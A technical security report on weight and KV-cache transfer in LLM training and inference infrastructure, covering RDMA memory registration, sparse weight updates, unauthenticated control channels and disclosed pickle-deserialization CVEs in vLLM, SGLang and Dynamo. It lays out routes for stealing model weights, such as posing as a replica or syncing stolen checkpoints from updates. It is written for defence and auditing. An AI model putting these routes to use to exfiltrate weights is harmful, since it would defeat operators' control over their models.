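Here K is the block's matrix of keys, with one row per token. S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. P is a random reordering of the rows, new for each block, and A is a secret mask. The same method applies to values. The receiver needs S, M and A to unscramble the block. It can work out P from very large numbers included in the mask. It doesn't need to restore the original row order, since each key encodes its token's position.

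Without the reordering, an attacker who could submit chosen prompts could solve for both matrices, S and M. In tests, KV-Cloak reduced the output of every attack to the level of random text and barely changed the models' benchmark scores. Adding random noise instead cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 0.668 to 0.283, and the calibrated attack still recovered nearly all the text from Llama-3.2-1B.

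The security claim is weaker for small blocks. Luo and colleagues call finding the keys infeasible, estimating the work as (b²d + bd²) × b!, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the size of each attention head. With 16 tokens per block, as in their accuracy tests, and a head size of 128, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A few modern GPUs could do that many in days or less, depending on the constant factors the formula leaves out. With 32 tokens per block, the figure is about 10⁴¹, which is infeasible.

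KV-Cloak took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 for AES, the standard encryption method. At its measured rate, KV-Cloak would scramble the 25 GB Qwen3-235B cache in about 0.4 seconds. But the AES figure comes from a serial PyTorch implementation. Ordinary processors have built-in AES instructions that can encrypt several gigabytes per second on each core, so the comparison doesn't show that encryption is impractical.

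### Could a KV transfer expose the weights?

Prefill and decode machines keep weights and KV caches in the same GPU memory, so a connection meant for caches could reach the weights if the software registered memory carelessly.

An engine might register the weights and the KV cache as a single range, for example by allocating one large block of GPU memory, dividing it between them, and registering the whole block. A library could also do this by accident if it rounds a registration up to the full allocation. Any machine with the cache's remote key could then access the weights, and it could copy them if the region allowed remote reads, which a pull requires.

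Alternatively, one process might register the weights and the cache as separate regions in the same protection domain. A KV connection could then reach the weights too, but only if the other machine had the weights' address and remote key. It would get both automatically if the transfer library sent its partners a list of everything the process has registered.

The published descriptions don't show either arrangement in an engine. Lucchesi and Hu mention only KV cache tensors when describing what vLLM's workers register for these transfers, and vLLM's guide doesn't mention weights. Licker and colleagues describe cache transfers and weight transfers as separate uses of fabric-lib, but don't say whether one inference process ever handles both. The memory registration function in their outline takes an address, a length and a device but no permissions, so a process that used it for both would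 probably give weights and caches the same access flags.

The second arrangement is more likely because the same libraries carry both weights and KV caches. SGLang's Tensor R-Fork registers live weights for reading through Mooncake, which SGLang also uses for KV caches. ModelExpress reads weights from running vLLM replicas through NIXL, the library behind vLLM's main KV connector. An operator who turned on both weight and KV-cache transfer would have weights and caches registered on the same GPUs. Whether a KV connection could then reach the weights would depend on how the engine sets up its processes and protection domains. Finding out would require reading the engine's source code or testing a running system.

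## What changes when only the altered weights are sent?

The training updates described so far send every weight, although about 99% of the stored BF16 values don't change after one step of reinforcement learning. Sending only the changed values cuts the data by a factor of roughly 30 to 130, so an update can travel over an ordinary internet connection. Inference workers then no longer need an RDMA link to the trainer, which affects where copies of the weights are kept and how someone could steal them.

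### Why most stored values stay the same

Trainers usually keep two copies of each weight: a 32-bit master copy (FP32), which the optimizer adjusts, and a BF16 copy, which the model computes with. The trainer makes the BF16 copy by rounding the master weight to the nearest BF16 value, and there are only 128 such values between one power of two and the next. After a small update, the master weight often still rounds to the same BF16 value, so the inference workers' copy would not change.

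Take a weight stored as 0.0100098. The next BF16 value up is 0.0100708, so the rounding boundary is halfway between them, at 0.0100403. Adam, the standard optimizer, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, a paper from February, used a learning rate of 0.000003. If every step pushes the weight upwards by that amount, the stored value changes only at the eleventh step:

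| Step | Master weight (FP32) | Stored value (BF16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100098 | 0.0100098 |
| 1 | 0.0100128 | 0.0100098 |
| 10 | 0.0100398 | 0.0100098 |
| 11 | 0.0100428 | 0.0100708 |

BF16 values are closer together near zero, so a single step could change a weight of 0.0005. But single steps can change only weights smaller than roughly 0.00077, and about 95% or more of the weights in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined were larger than that. Updates also often reverse direction and partly cancel, so many weights take longer to change than the one in the example.

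Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1% of weights changed per step, and never more than 2%, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training framework of Scitix, the company behind FlashBoot, reports similar rates in models with up to 671 billion parameters. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), from NVIDIA and Aalto University, reports 0.6 to 1.2% in six models over the first five steps, but about 2% in later steps on two Qwen3 models.

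The share of weights that changes depends heavily on the number format. In one run, Hu and colleagues found that 99.5% of the FP32 master weights changed, compared with 2.4% of the values in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in FP8. The share also depends on the learning rate. Pre-training uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, so its updates would change far more of the stored values.

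### Sending the changes exactly

A lossless sparse update has five steps:

1. **Compare.** The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous version, bit by bit.
2. **Record.** For each changed value, it records the position and the new value.
3. **Send.** It compresses these two lists and sends them.
4. **Overwrite.** The inference worker writes the new values into its own copy at those positions.
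5. **Verify.** The worker computes a hash of the complete result and compares it with the trainer's. In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, a worker that finds a mismatch discards the result and starts again from a full copy.

The trainer sends new values so that the receiver can copy their exact bits over the old ones. Adding differences to the old values could introduce rounding errors, which would build up over many updates.

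The comparison has to cover individual values because skipping unchanged tensors would save almost nothing. Hu and colleagues found that about 95% of tensors contained at least one changed value. Even in a mixture-of-experts model, 98% of expert tensors changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

In SparseRL-Sync, each position adds four bytes, so a changed value costs six bytes instead of the two it takes in a full update. If a fraction ρ of the values changes, the data shrinks by a factor of:

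2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

At a change rate of 0.62%, this reduces the data sent by a factor of 54. Storing the gaps between positions, which usually fit in two bytes, and compressing each value to about 1.2 bytes lowers the total to 3.2 bytes per changed weight and raises the factor to about 100. Across four models, Hu and colleagues calculate reductions of 32 to 54 times without compression and 60 to 101 times with it.

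Their timed tests used the uncompressed form. On a 106-billion-parameter model with 64 training and 64 inference GPUs, broadcasting an update without RDMA took 2.3 seconds instead of 45.6. They list about one second for terabyte-scale models, but they projected their 671-billion-parameter results from the smaller test rather than measuring them. The evidence that the method is exact is stronger. In a 500-step run on a 30-billion-parameter model, the reconstructed weights matched a full update bit for bit every time.

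### Training over the public internet

Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSESync on grail, a platform where anonymous volunteers around the world run the inference workers. The trainer uploaded its updates to cloud object storage, and the volunteers downloaded them over connections of about 400 megabits per second. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the average update was 108 MB, 130 times smaller than the full 14 GB model. A worker could download, apply and check an update in 3.9 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for the full model.

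A worker that joins late or misses an update can't use the latest changes alone, because they apply only to the previous version of the weights. PULSESync also stores a full copy of the weights, called an anchor, every 50 updates. The worker downloads the latest anchor and applies the later updates in order.

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a similar method for TRL, the company's open-source training library. The trainer uploads a file of changes to a Bucket, a type of storage on Hugging Face's site, and sends the inference server a short message with the file's name. The server downloads the file, applies the changes to a copy of the weights in host memory, and loads the affected tensors into vLLM. By default, every tenth upload is an anchor.

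In Hugging Face's demonstration, the trainer ran on a machine with one GPU, while vLLM and the task environment ran in separate hosted containers. They had no shared cluster, RDMA or private network. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, updates shrank from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. One logged update took 9.4 seconds, but text generation stopped for only 1.1 seconds. The trillion parameters in the post's title are an extrapolation, since the demonstrations used models with fewer than 2 billion.

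### NeMo-DCR at a trillion parameters

NeMo-DCR is the largest published test. Its trainers and workers were in two Amazon cloud regions, and each machine had up to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth between the regions. Sending a full one-trillion-parameter checkpoint through object storage took 87.5 minutes, while NeMo-DCR's updates took 2.5 to 5 minutes. For models from 30 billion to one trillion parameters, updates were 12 to 40 times faster than full transfers.

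The trillion-parameter model was synthetic, and the team changed 3% or 5% of its weights at random. These rates are higher than those measured in training, so real updates would probably transfer faster than the test suggests. In comparisons run by NeMo-DCR's developers using real updates to Qwen3-235B, NeMo-DCR took 28.5 seconds, compared with 209 for AReaL-DTE (another sparse system) and 793 for PULSESync.

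NeMo-DCR mostly sends XOR masks, which mark the bits that differ between the old and new values, instead of the new values themselves. In the NeMo-DCR paper's example, a stored value goes from 0.50390625 to 0.5078125. The last two bits change from 01 to 10, so the mask is fourteen zeros followed by 11. Masks compress well because they are mostly zeros, and in tests on two Qwen3 models this cut the size of updates by 38 to 40%. However, applying a mask twice restores the old value, so if an update fails partway, NeMo-DCR retries by sending the new values themselves.

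Finding the changed weights also takes time. With 32 training GPUs, the NeMo-DCR team found that sending all the weights is faster once the link between clusters exceeds about 200 gigabits per second. In Prime Intellect's test, the eight network cards in one machine have 16 times that bandwidth. Hu and colleagues measured at least a tenfold speedup in broadcast time with sparse updates on an RDMA network, but that time may not include the search for changes. Sparse updates are therefore most useful between data centres, and full RDMA transfers can still be better within one.

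### More full copies, but less open trainer memory

A worker that receives only the changed weights still needs a full copy of the model to run it. Every new site therefore adds at least one full copy, on machines the operator may control less closely than its main cluster. Grail's volunteers received full copies of models trained from open weights. If a company used volunteers this way for a secret model, each volunteer could keep a copy. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, is a more realistic case. According to Hugging Face, it trains in one region and runs inference in others, and each cluster rebuilds the weights from changes in shared storage.

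PULSESync also keeps full copies of the weights, called anchors, in that storage. It holds the ten latest anchors and the 100 latest updates, about 151 GB in total for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone with permission to read the storage can download an anchor over an ordinary internet connection, without access to the cluster's RDMA network. NeMo-DCR's storage holds less, because the system deletes each update once all the workers have applied it. New workers in NeMo-DCR copy the current version from another worker or receive a full transfer.

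Sending only the altered weights can reduce the trainer's exposure. A trainer that uploads its changes doesn't need a remotely readable buffer, unlike the trainers in vLLM's pull engine and prime-rl. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the trainer accepted no incoming connections. Systems that already push weights gain little from this, and trainers may still use RDMA among themselves.

Comparing versions of the weights often requires an extra copy in the trainer's host memory. For a 550-billion-parameter model, NeMo-DCR keeps about 36 GB for each of 32 training GPUs. Remote machines don't need access to this memory.

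| System | How updates travel | Full copies in shared storage | Lasting extra copy in host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseRL-Sync | NCCL broadcast | Not needed | None |
| PULSESync | Object storage | Every 50 updates | Trainer |
| TRL | Hugging Face Bucket | Every 10 updates | Trainer and inference server |
| NeMo-DCR | Object storage, or direct links to a relay | Not needed for updates | Trainers |

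PULSESync's hashes and signed file lists let workers detect a corrupted or forged update, but they don't stop anyone with access to the storage from reading the update. NeMo-DCR's failure handling assumes that no participant is malicious and that its network channels are trusted or authenticated.

### What a stolen update is worth

One update contains about 1% of the model's values, and the model can't run without the rest. Later updates reveal fewer new weights, because many of the same weights change again. By the tenth update in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, about three quarters of the changed positions had already appeared in earlier updates. At that run's change rate, the first ten or so updates together would reveal about 3% of the weights. XOR masks reveal even less, since they show which bits flipped but not the weights' values.

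This protection disappears if training started from a public model. A thief who has every update from the first step onward can then download the starting weights and rebuild the trained model.

Someone who has stolen an earlier version of a secret model is in the same position. They can keep their copy identical to the operator's by applying each later update. The updates are small but carry all the progress made in training. In the grail test, they raised scores by about 50 percentage points on both a mathematics and a coding benchmark. They averaged 108 MB and were sent about every six minutes, a rate of 0.3 MB per second, which is less than a typical video stream uses.

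The flow would be larger for a frontier model. Fireworks AI, an inference company, measured 20.3 GiB per update for a 1,024 GiB model, according to Hugging Face. With a new update every 263 seconds, as in RadixArk's run, copying every update would take about 0.7 gigabits per second. But a thief doesn't need every intermediate version. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart, more than 97% were still identical, so catching up occasionally would require copying far less data.

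Going back to full updates wouldn't remove this risk. The sparsity comes from how training changes the weights, so an intruder on an inference worker could compare successive versions and send out only the differences. Sparse synchronization saves the intruder that work and, where updates pass through shared storage, makes the differences available to anyone with permission to read that storage.

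## How are addresses and keys handed out, and where has that failed?

When updates travel through shared storage, the storage service controls who can read them. With RDMA, the control channel does. The network card checks keys, permissions and connections, but not which program or person made a request. Anyone who can get the key and set up a connection can use the RDMA path.

An intruder with access to a control channel could pose as a new replica, request an existing replica's transfer details, and copy its weights. They could also publish false details so that new replicas load weights the intruder chose. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo warns of both problems in general terms, stating that any machine on the network can list the workers and alter the routing data if the discovery service has no authentication.

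### What each system publishes

SGLang gives out transfer details over HTTP. A new R-Fork replica uses the same request to get the details for reading weights as one of LMSYS's trainers uses to get the details for writing them. The memory region's permissions determine what the caller can do with the reply. The code change that added this request, *support non disturbing remote instance weight loader v2* (amysaq2023, 2025), does not mention authentication in its description, but SGLang may still apply a server-wide check.

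By default, SGLang's server accepts connections only from its own machine, but Antiproof, a security site, points out that every serving example in the official installation guide makes it listen on all network interfaces. R-Fork needs the server to accept connections from other machines, since the new replica usually runs on a different one.

ModelExpress has a central server that keeps a list of sources in either Redis, an in-memory database, or Kubernetes, which runs programs on a cluster's machines in units called pods. Dynamo's management software can give every Dynamo pod the server's address, and NVIDIA's example address uses unencrypted HTTP. The server listens on all network interfaces by default, according to ModelExpress's page on Lib.rs, a catalogue of Rust software.

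How much memory each published key covers depends on how ModelExpress registers the weights. By default it registers each tensor separately, which takes tens of thousands of registrations for a large model. NVIDIA offers two faster options. One registers each underlying memory allocation once, which cuts the number of registrations by 80 to 99%. The other puts everything that a GPU allocates while loading into one range of addresses and registers the used part as a single region, so one key can cover the GPU's whole shard. Current software can therefore register whole allocations, which is one way a KV connection could reach the weights, but NVIDIA's description doesn't show KV caches and weights sharing an allocation.

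NIXL has no control channel of its own. According to its documentation, the application exchanges the metadata through a side channel or a central service such as etcd or Redis. etcd is a database that many clusters use for shared configuration. etcd's *Transport security model* states that authentication is off by default and that a cluster without security features "can expose its data to any clients".

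Dynamo has moved away from etcd. On Kubernetes, its workers now find each other through Kubernetes' own records by default. The Kubernetes API server checks each pod's service account, an identity for programs, before allowing a read or write. For operators who still use etcd, NVIDIA recommends passwords or mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. vLLM's NIXL connector instead opens a side-channel port on the inference server. vLLM's *Security* page describes all communication between machines, including KV-cache transfer, as "insecure by default".

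In vLLM's weight-transfer system, the trainer calls the inference server to set up the connection, start the update, deliver the weights and finish. vLLM's source code confirms that the HTTP routes for these calls exist only if the operator has turned on development mode. The documentation does not mention a login, and vLLM accepts updates from any program that follows its published format, even one that runs no vLLM code. An intruder who could reach the routes might therefore be able to pause the model or replace its weights. Extracting weights through the routes would be harder, because they are for delivering weights to the server.

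Dynamo has similar routes for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA says a trainer can ask the frontend for a list of live vLLM workers and their administration addresses, then use those addresses to pause a worker and update its weights. In clusters run by Dynamo's management software, the server behind these routes is on by default. NVIDIA says that anything in the cluster can reach the server and that it does not authenticate callers.

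Perplexity's fabric-lib describes each registered region in a form that programs can convert to bytes and send to each other. The application controls who receives these descriptions.

| System | Who gives out access | Default authentication | Default encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| fabric-lib | The application | Not found | Not found |
| SGLang | Each replica's HTTP server | Not found | Not found |
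| ModelExpress | Central server | Not found | None in NVIDIA's example address |
| NIXL with etcd | Central database | None | Not found |
| NIXL in vLLM | Side-channel port on each server | "Insecure by default" | "Insecure by default" |
| vLLM weight transfer | Each inference server, called by the trainer | Routes are off by default; login not found | Not found |
| Dynamo worker control | Each worker, through a cluster service | None | Not found |

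A check may still exist where a row is marked "Not found". The rows for etcd, vLLM's NIXL connector and Dynamo are more certain because their developers document the lack of protection.

Control messages can also reveal users' prompts to an eavesdropper who hasn't stolen the KV cache. Inference engines announce which cache blocks they have stored so that Dynamo can send a request to a machine that already holds some of the blocks it needs. Some of these announcements contain token IDs, which anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn back into text. Dynamo's own version contains hashes instead, but an eavesdropper can still test guesses against them. NVIDIA adds neither authentication nor encryption when these messages travel over ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

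### Two flaws in vLLM's Mooncake integration

In March and April 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed two serious flaws in the code that connects vLLM to Mooncake for KV-cache transfer. Each flaw let an attacker run code on an inference machine by sending it a message, but only if the deployment used the Mooncake integration.

The cause was pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes. Pickled data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the data, so a program that unpickles a message from an untrusted sender may run that sender's code. vLLM received pickled messages over ZeroMQ sockets without checking who had sent them.

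The first flaw, CVE-2025-29783, affected vLLM versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.0. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The official record in GCVE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) rates it 9.1. Both scores assume the same conditions, with the attacker on an adjacent network and holding low-level privileges.

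These two sources agree about the unsafe loading but disagree about how exposed the sockets were. The official record describes the sockets as listening on all network interfaces. The developers originally made the same claim in their advisory but later crossed it out, and the advisory points to a private address configured in Mooncake's settings.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-32444, was in another part of the same integration, in a receiving function that automatically unpickled messages. It affected versions from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5. For this flaw, the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-32444* confirms that the sockets listened on all interfaces. An attacker with a network route to the machine needed no privileges.

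OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) scores the second flaw at the maximum of 10.0, while OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives it 9.8. The scores differ because the 10.0 score assumes that an attacker could affect systems beyond the vulnerable program. The advisory for the second flaw came out six weeks after the one for the first, so operators who had upgraded to 0.8.0 to fix the first flaw were still exposed to the second.

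Neither record shows that anyone used these flaws to steal weights. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the first flaw on the day it became public. GCVE lists a 1.7% chance of that flaw being exploited within 30 days, estimated in April 2026 with a statistical model called EPSS.

### Why running code on a host is worse than reading its memory

An RDMA read returns only what one region holds at that moment, usually a GPU's shard or a staging buffer. Code running inside the inference service has all of the service's access, so it can read the weights on every GPU the service uses, along with users' prompts and KV caches. It can also send them out over an ordinary network connection, so region permissions and remote keys don't protect them. Containers and restricted accounts can limit the damage elsewhere on the machine, but the service has to be able to read its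 weights to run the model.

One machine often holds only part of a large model, but an intruder on that machine can try to get the rest by posing as a new replica. In a cluster with ModelExpress, a compromised pod is on the right network and may already have the server's address and an accepted identity.

The pod may also hold credentials for the stored checkpoint. When ModelExpress loads a first replica from cloud storage, the worker uses its own storage credentials. NVIDIA notes that these do not pass through the ModelExpress server, which protects them if someone breaks into the server but not if someone breaks into the worker. An intruder with those credentials could download the complete model without reading any GPU memory.

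### Later flaws

SGLang had the same kind of mistake. In March 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that two SGLang features unpickled network messages without authentication. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-3060, was in a system that runs a model's encoder separately from the rest of it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed it. According to CERT/CC, the possible consequences of an attack include data theft and spread to other machines.

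In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another case, CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for mixture-of-experts models. The system's ZeroMQ socket listened on a network address that other machines could reach. There was no patch at the time, and SGLang's maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, which stores data without instructions, but pickle was still the default.

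NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in Dynamo on 4 August 2026. The most severe, CVE-2026-24254, let an attacker write outside the intended memory in the part that serves multimodal models, which could lead to code execution. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24254* (2026) lists versions up to 1.1.0 as affected. Another flaw, CVE-2026-47617, let an attacker make Dynamo's media fetcher send requests to addresses the attacker chose, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47617* (2026).

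| Flaw | Affected software | Feature that must be in use | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.7.3 | Mooncake integration | 9.0 or 9.1 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | Mooncake integration | 9.8 or 10.0 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | KV transfer through PyNcclPipe, older V0 engine | "Moderate" (Red Hat) |
| CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 | Separate encoder | 9.8 |
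| CVE-2026-14890 | SGLang up to 0.5.14 | Expert backup | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-24254 | Dynamo up to 1.1.0 | Multimodal serving | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-47617 | Dynamo | Multimodal media fetcher | 7.5 |

The table covers only 2025 for vLLM and omits ModelExpress. No advisory for NIXL turned up. In June 2026, CVELogic's *kvcache-ai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* had no entry for Mooncake itself. Its only entry for the organisation that publishes Mooncake was a flaw in KTransformers, an inference engine that also unpickled messages from an open ZeroMQ socket. A short list may mean only that few people have looked for flaws.

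The vLLM and SGLang flaws were all in ordinary messaging code, and an attacker could exploit them without guessing a remote key or bypassing a network card's checks. On this evidence, someone trying to steal weights would probably find it easier to attack the software around the RDMA transfer than the transfer itself.

### Does a private network solve the problem?

The developers say these services belong on a private network. vLLM's security page tells operators to isolate the machines in a multi-machine deployment. A comment in one of vLLM's reinforcement learning examples warns that the services the example uses are open to remote code execution if malicious parties can reach them. NVIDIA bases Dynamo's security on the assumptions that outsiders cannot reach the internal services and can reach the frontend only through a gateway that authenticates them.

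Network isolation reduces the danger. Red Hat, which sells software that includes vLLM, rated CVE-2025-47277 as only moderate. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* explains that the company's products put vLLM machines on an isolated network by default, so fewer attackers could reach the flaw.

But the same flaw shows how isolation can fail without the operator noticing. vLLM let operators choose a private address for these KV transfers. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* reports that the underlying PyTorch component listened on every interface regardless of that setting. An operator could follow the instructions and still have an open port on a public network, unless a firewall blocked it.

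The Dynamo media flaw exposes another weakness, in internal services that trust every caller on the private network. The frontend has to accept requests from outside, and a multimodal request can contain the address of an image or video to fetch. If an attacker can redirect that fetch, the resulting request comes from inside the network, and those services can't distinguish it from a legitimate one. CERT.hr's record mentions only information disclosure and doesn't show that the flaw could reach transfer details.

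Automatic scaling makes the boundary harder to define. The fixed membership of an NCCL group kept extra machines out, although it was never meant as a security check. With ModelExpress, a new replica can copy the weights and become a source without an operator's approval. Replicas would also register themselves with the Planner that LMSYS proposed for R-Fork, for which LMSYS describes a health check but no identity check.

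vLLM's version of R-Fork for Ascend chips does require a seed key to get a source's details. However, anyone who knew a worker's configuration and layout could probably compute the same key, so it is better at preventing mismatched layouts than at keeping intruders out.

In a cluster like this, the private network includes every pod that Kubernetes places on it. That may be acceptable if the cluster runs only one inference service. If it also runs data-processing jobs, researchers' notebooks or sandboxes for agents, an intruder who breaks into any of them could gain access to the control channel. NVIDIA acknowledges this problem in its guidelines: "Network reachability is not authorization". A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can restrict which pods may contact each other, but Dynamo's management software does not install one by default.

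Automatic scaling doesn't require an open control channel, because each new pod receives a service account that Kubernetes can check, whatever machine the pod runs on. Dynamo already uses these accounts for discovery. But the worker-control service in the same deployment, which a trainer can use to replace a model's weights, accepts any caller in the cluster.

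## Which machines end up holding weights that others can read?

Every trainer and inference machine holds at least part of the model, but not all of them have to let other machines read it. A pull needs a source that allows remote reads. That source is the trainers in vLLM's engine and prime-rl, and mainly the running replicas in R-Fork, ModelExpress and TensorHub. A push doesn't need remote reads, but SGLang's inference workers appear to allow them even when trainers only push weights to them, because SGLang registers their memory the same way for receiving pushes as for serving reads.

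The table lists the memory in each design that holds weights and that software has registered for RDMA:

| Design | Registered memory | Remote reading | How long it stays registered | Who gets the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fabric-lib (push) | Live weights on inference GPUs; send buffers on trainers | Not needed; not stated whether allowed | Not stated | Trainers |
| Miles with SGLang (push) | Each inference GPU's whole shard; host copies on trainers | Not needed, but apparently allowed on inference GPUs | From start-up | Trainers, and new replicas that ask |
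| vLLM with RDT (pull) | Buffer of packed slices on each trainer | Needed | From start-up | Inference workers |
| prime-rl (pull) | Staging arena on each trainer | Needed | From start-up | Inference workers, through ModelExpress |
| R-Fork (copy from a replica) | Each serving GPU's whole shard | Needed | Until eviction or process exit | New replicas that send an HTTP request |
| ModelExpress (copy from a replica) | Each serving GPU's whole shard | Needed | While the replica is a source | New replicas with a matching source ID |
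| TensorHub (copy from any holder) | Live weights on trainers and replicas; sometimes a host copy | Needed | Until the worker withdraws the registration | Workers that request that version |

The table omits systems that use NCCL, such as Poolside's, because both sides run code for every transfer and NCCL manages the network buffers. It also omits sparse updates sent through object storage, where the storage service controls who can read the full copies.

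### What permissions do the libraries ask for?

A trainer that pushes weights needs only remote write access to the receiver's memory, but the library it uses may allow remote reads too. Registering memory is slow, and a program using a general-purpose library may later need either reads or writes, so it is convenient to allow both from the start.

Rice's short example grants more access than it needs. The sender and receiver run the same script and register their tensors with the same flags, so the sender's tensor allows remote writes even though the transfer never uses them. This does little harm, since the sender never publishes the tensor's address or key. In a second version, which spreads the transfer over several queue pairs, Rice configures the sender's queue pairs to accept no incoming operations. The sender's card would then refuse a remote write over those connections even from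 a machine that had the key.

fabric-lib has one registration function for all purposes. In the outline that Licker and colleagues give, each call returns a local handle for sending from the memory and a descriptor for receiving into it. The descriptor includes a remote key for each network card. The caller can't ask for one without the other, so every region probably accepts remote writes, including the trainers' send buffers. The paper doesn't say whether the regions also accept reads. The library has no read operation, so its developers had no need to allow them. The code is public, and an operator can check.

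The *Transfer Engine* page of Mooncake's documentation describes connections between network cards that carry both RDMA reads and writes, so the connection-level check would not stop a read. Another copy of the page describes registered buffers as open to "RDMA Read/Write" but adds that each buffer can have separate permissions, so Mooncake's library may let a caller register memory for writing only.

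**An SGLang inference worker that receives pushed weights from Miles probably holds a copy of the weights that other machines can read for as long as the worker runs.** According to LMSYS, in Miles's direct-write mode each SGLang engine registers its weights through the same start-up option that makes it a source for R-Fork. New R-Fork replicas fetch weights from this memory with one-sided reads, so the registration has to allow remote reads. It also has to allow remote writes, because Miles writes new weights into the same memory. This conclusion is based on the published descriptions, not on a test, and Miles uses its own branch of SGLang, which could register memory differently.

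The trainers in that system send weights from host copies, which they also register with Mooncake. LMSYS doesn't say what permissions those registrations have, but if they allow reads, the trainers expose another copy of the model. In LMSYS's Kimi K2 test, each pipeline stage had 32 training GPUs, and a replica had 32 different shards. By LMSYS's mapping rule, each training GPU would supply its stage's layers for one of those shards. Together, the host copies would make up one complete model, about 1 TB in FP8.

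The evidence for NIXL is less direct. NVIDIA's *NIXL Connect API* documents a Python interface in Dynamo that has one operation to register memory for remote workers to read and another to register memory for them to write. The permissions set on the network card may not reflect this distinction, because NIXL builds on UCX, a general communication library, and UCX normally makes the registration request. Open MPI, a library for supercomputers, also uses UCX. In the source code hosted by the University of Tsukuba, Open MPI can request remote reads, remote writes and atomic operations separately from UCX, but it requests full access if no specific permission has been set.

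UCX's interface therefore lets a caller request write-only registration, but it is unclear whether NIXL does. If it doesn't, the buffers that vLLM's workers pull weights into would also be readable, although only the trainers' buffers need to be.

An operator can test whether memory that should accept only writes can also be read. From a machine that already has a connection, the address and the key, they can post a one-sided read of that memory. If the read returns data, the permissions are wider than a push requires.

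### Why registrations are broad and long-lived

A cautious design would register only the memory it needs, just before a transfer, and withdraw the registration afterwards. But registration is slow, so repeating it for every transfer would add a lot of time. LMSYS needed tens of seconds to register a whole copy of the weights, which is longer than a complete Kimi K2 update takes in its final design.

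To get around this, LMSYS developers first worked on registering, sending and deregistering the weights in overlapping batches. They also considered moving the model off the GPU while keeping its registration intact. They settled on the host copy that stays registered.

R-Fork incurs this delay once per replica, at start-up, so a replica that serves for a week is readable for the whole week, even though a new replica needs only seconds to copy its weights. LMSYS attributes the delay to the RDMA driver and asks readers for ideas on how to fix it.

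Developers can also save time by registering memory in larger pieces. NVIDIA's ModelExpress registers each tensor separately by default, but it also offers per-allocation and single-region options. For a model with 40,000 tensors, registering by allocation would leave between 400 and 8,000 regions. PyTorch usually takes GPU memory in large blocks and divides each block among many tensors, so a key for one block may also give access to unrelated data in that block. With the single-region option, one key gives access to everything the GPU allocated while loading. Memory that the engine allocates later, such as a KV cache created after loading, should fall outside that region.

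A new replica needs every tensor, so ModelExpress has to give it access to all of them whether the operator registers each tensor separately or registers one broad memory region. Per-tensor keys would therefore limit what a thief could read only if a single key leaked, or if the system gave different readers access to different tensors. The larger danger of a broad region is that it may include data that nobody meant to share.

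Memory windows can also give different machines different rights, so they might solve both problems, but none of the systems in the first table is described as using them. NVIDIA's *Optimized Memory Access*, which documents an older driver, warns that memory windows don't work with peer memory clients, the driver modules that give a network card access to GPU memory. GPU memory can now also be registered through dmabuf, a Linux mechanism for sharing buffers between devices, and the warning may not apply to memory registered that way. ModelExpress uses dmabuf for the single-region option.

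LMSYS plans to test allocating GPU memory in huge pages, which are much larger than normal pages and so leave the network card with fewer addresses to track. It expects this to make registering and deregistering memory fast enough that a trainer could register its copy of the weights at the time of transfer.

### Counting the readable machines

For example, vLLM reports a Kimi K2 test with 32 training machines and 16 inference machines. Each of the four inference replicas spread about 2 TB of weights over 32 GPUs on four machines, so each GPU held about 62.5 GB and each machine about 0.5 TB.

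The number of readable machines depends on how that cluster distributes its weights:

| Method | Readable training machines | Readable inference machines | Complete copies readable at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-only push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push to SGLang with R-Fork's option | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Staged pull | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Running replicas as sources | 0 | 16 | 4 |

These numbers are the minimum for each method. A library that permits reads on every region it registers could raise any row to 48 machines, though the amount of data would still vary.

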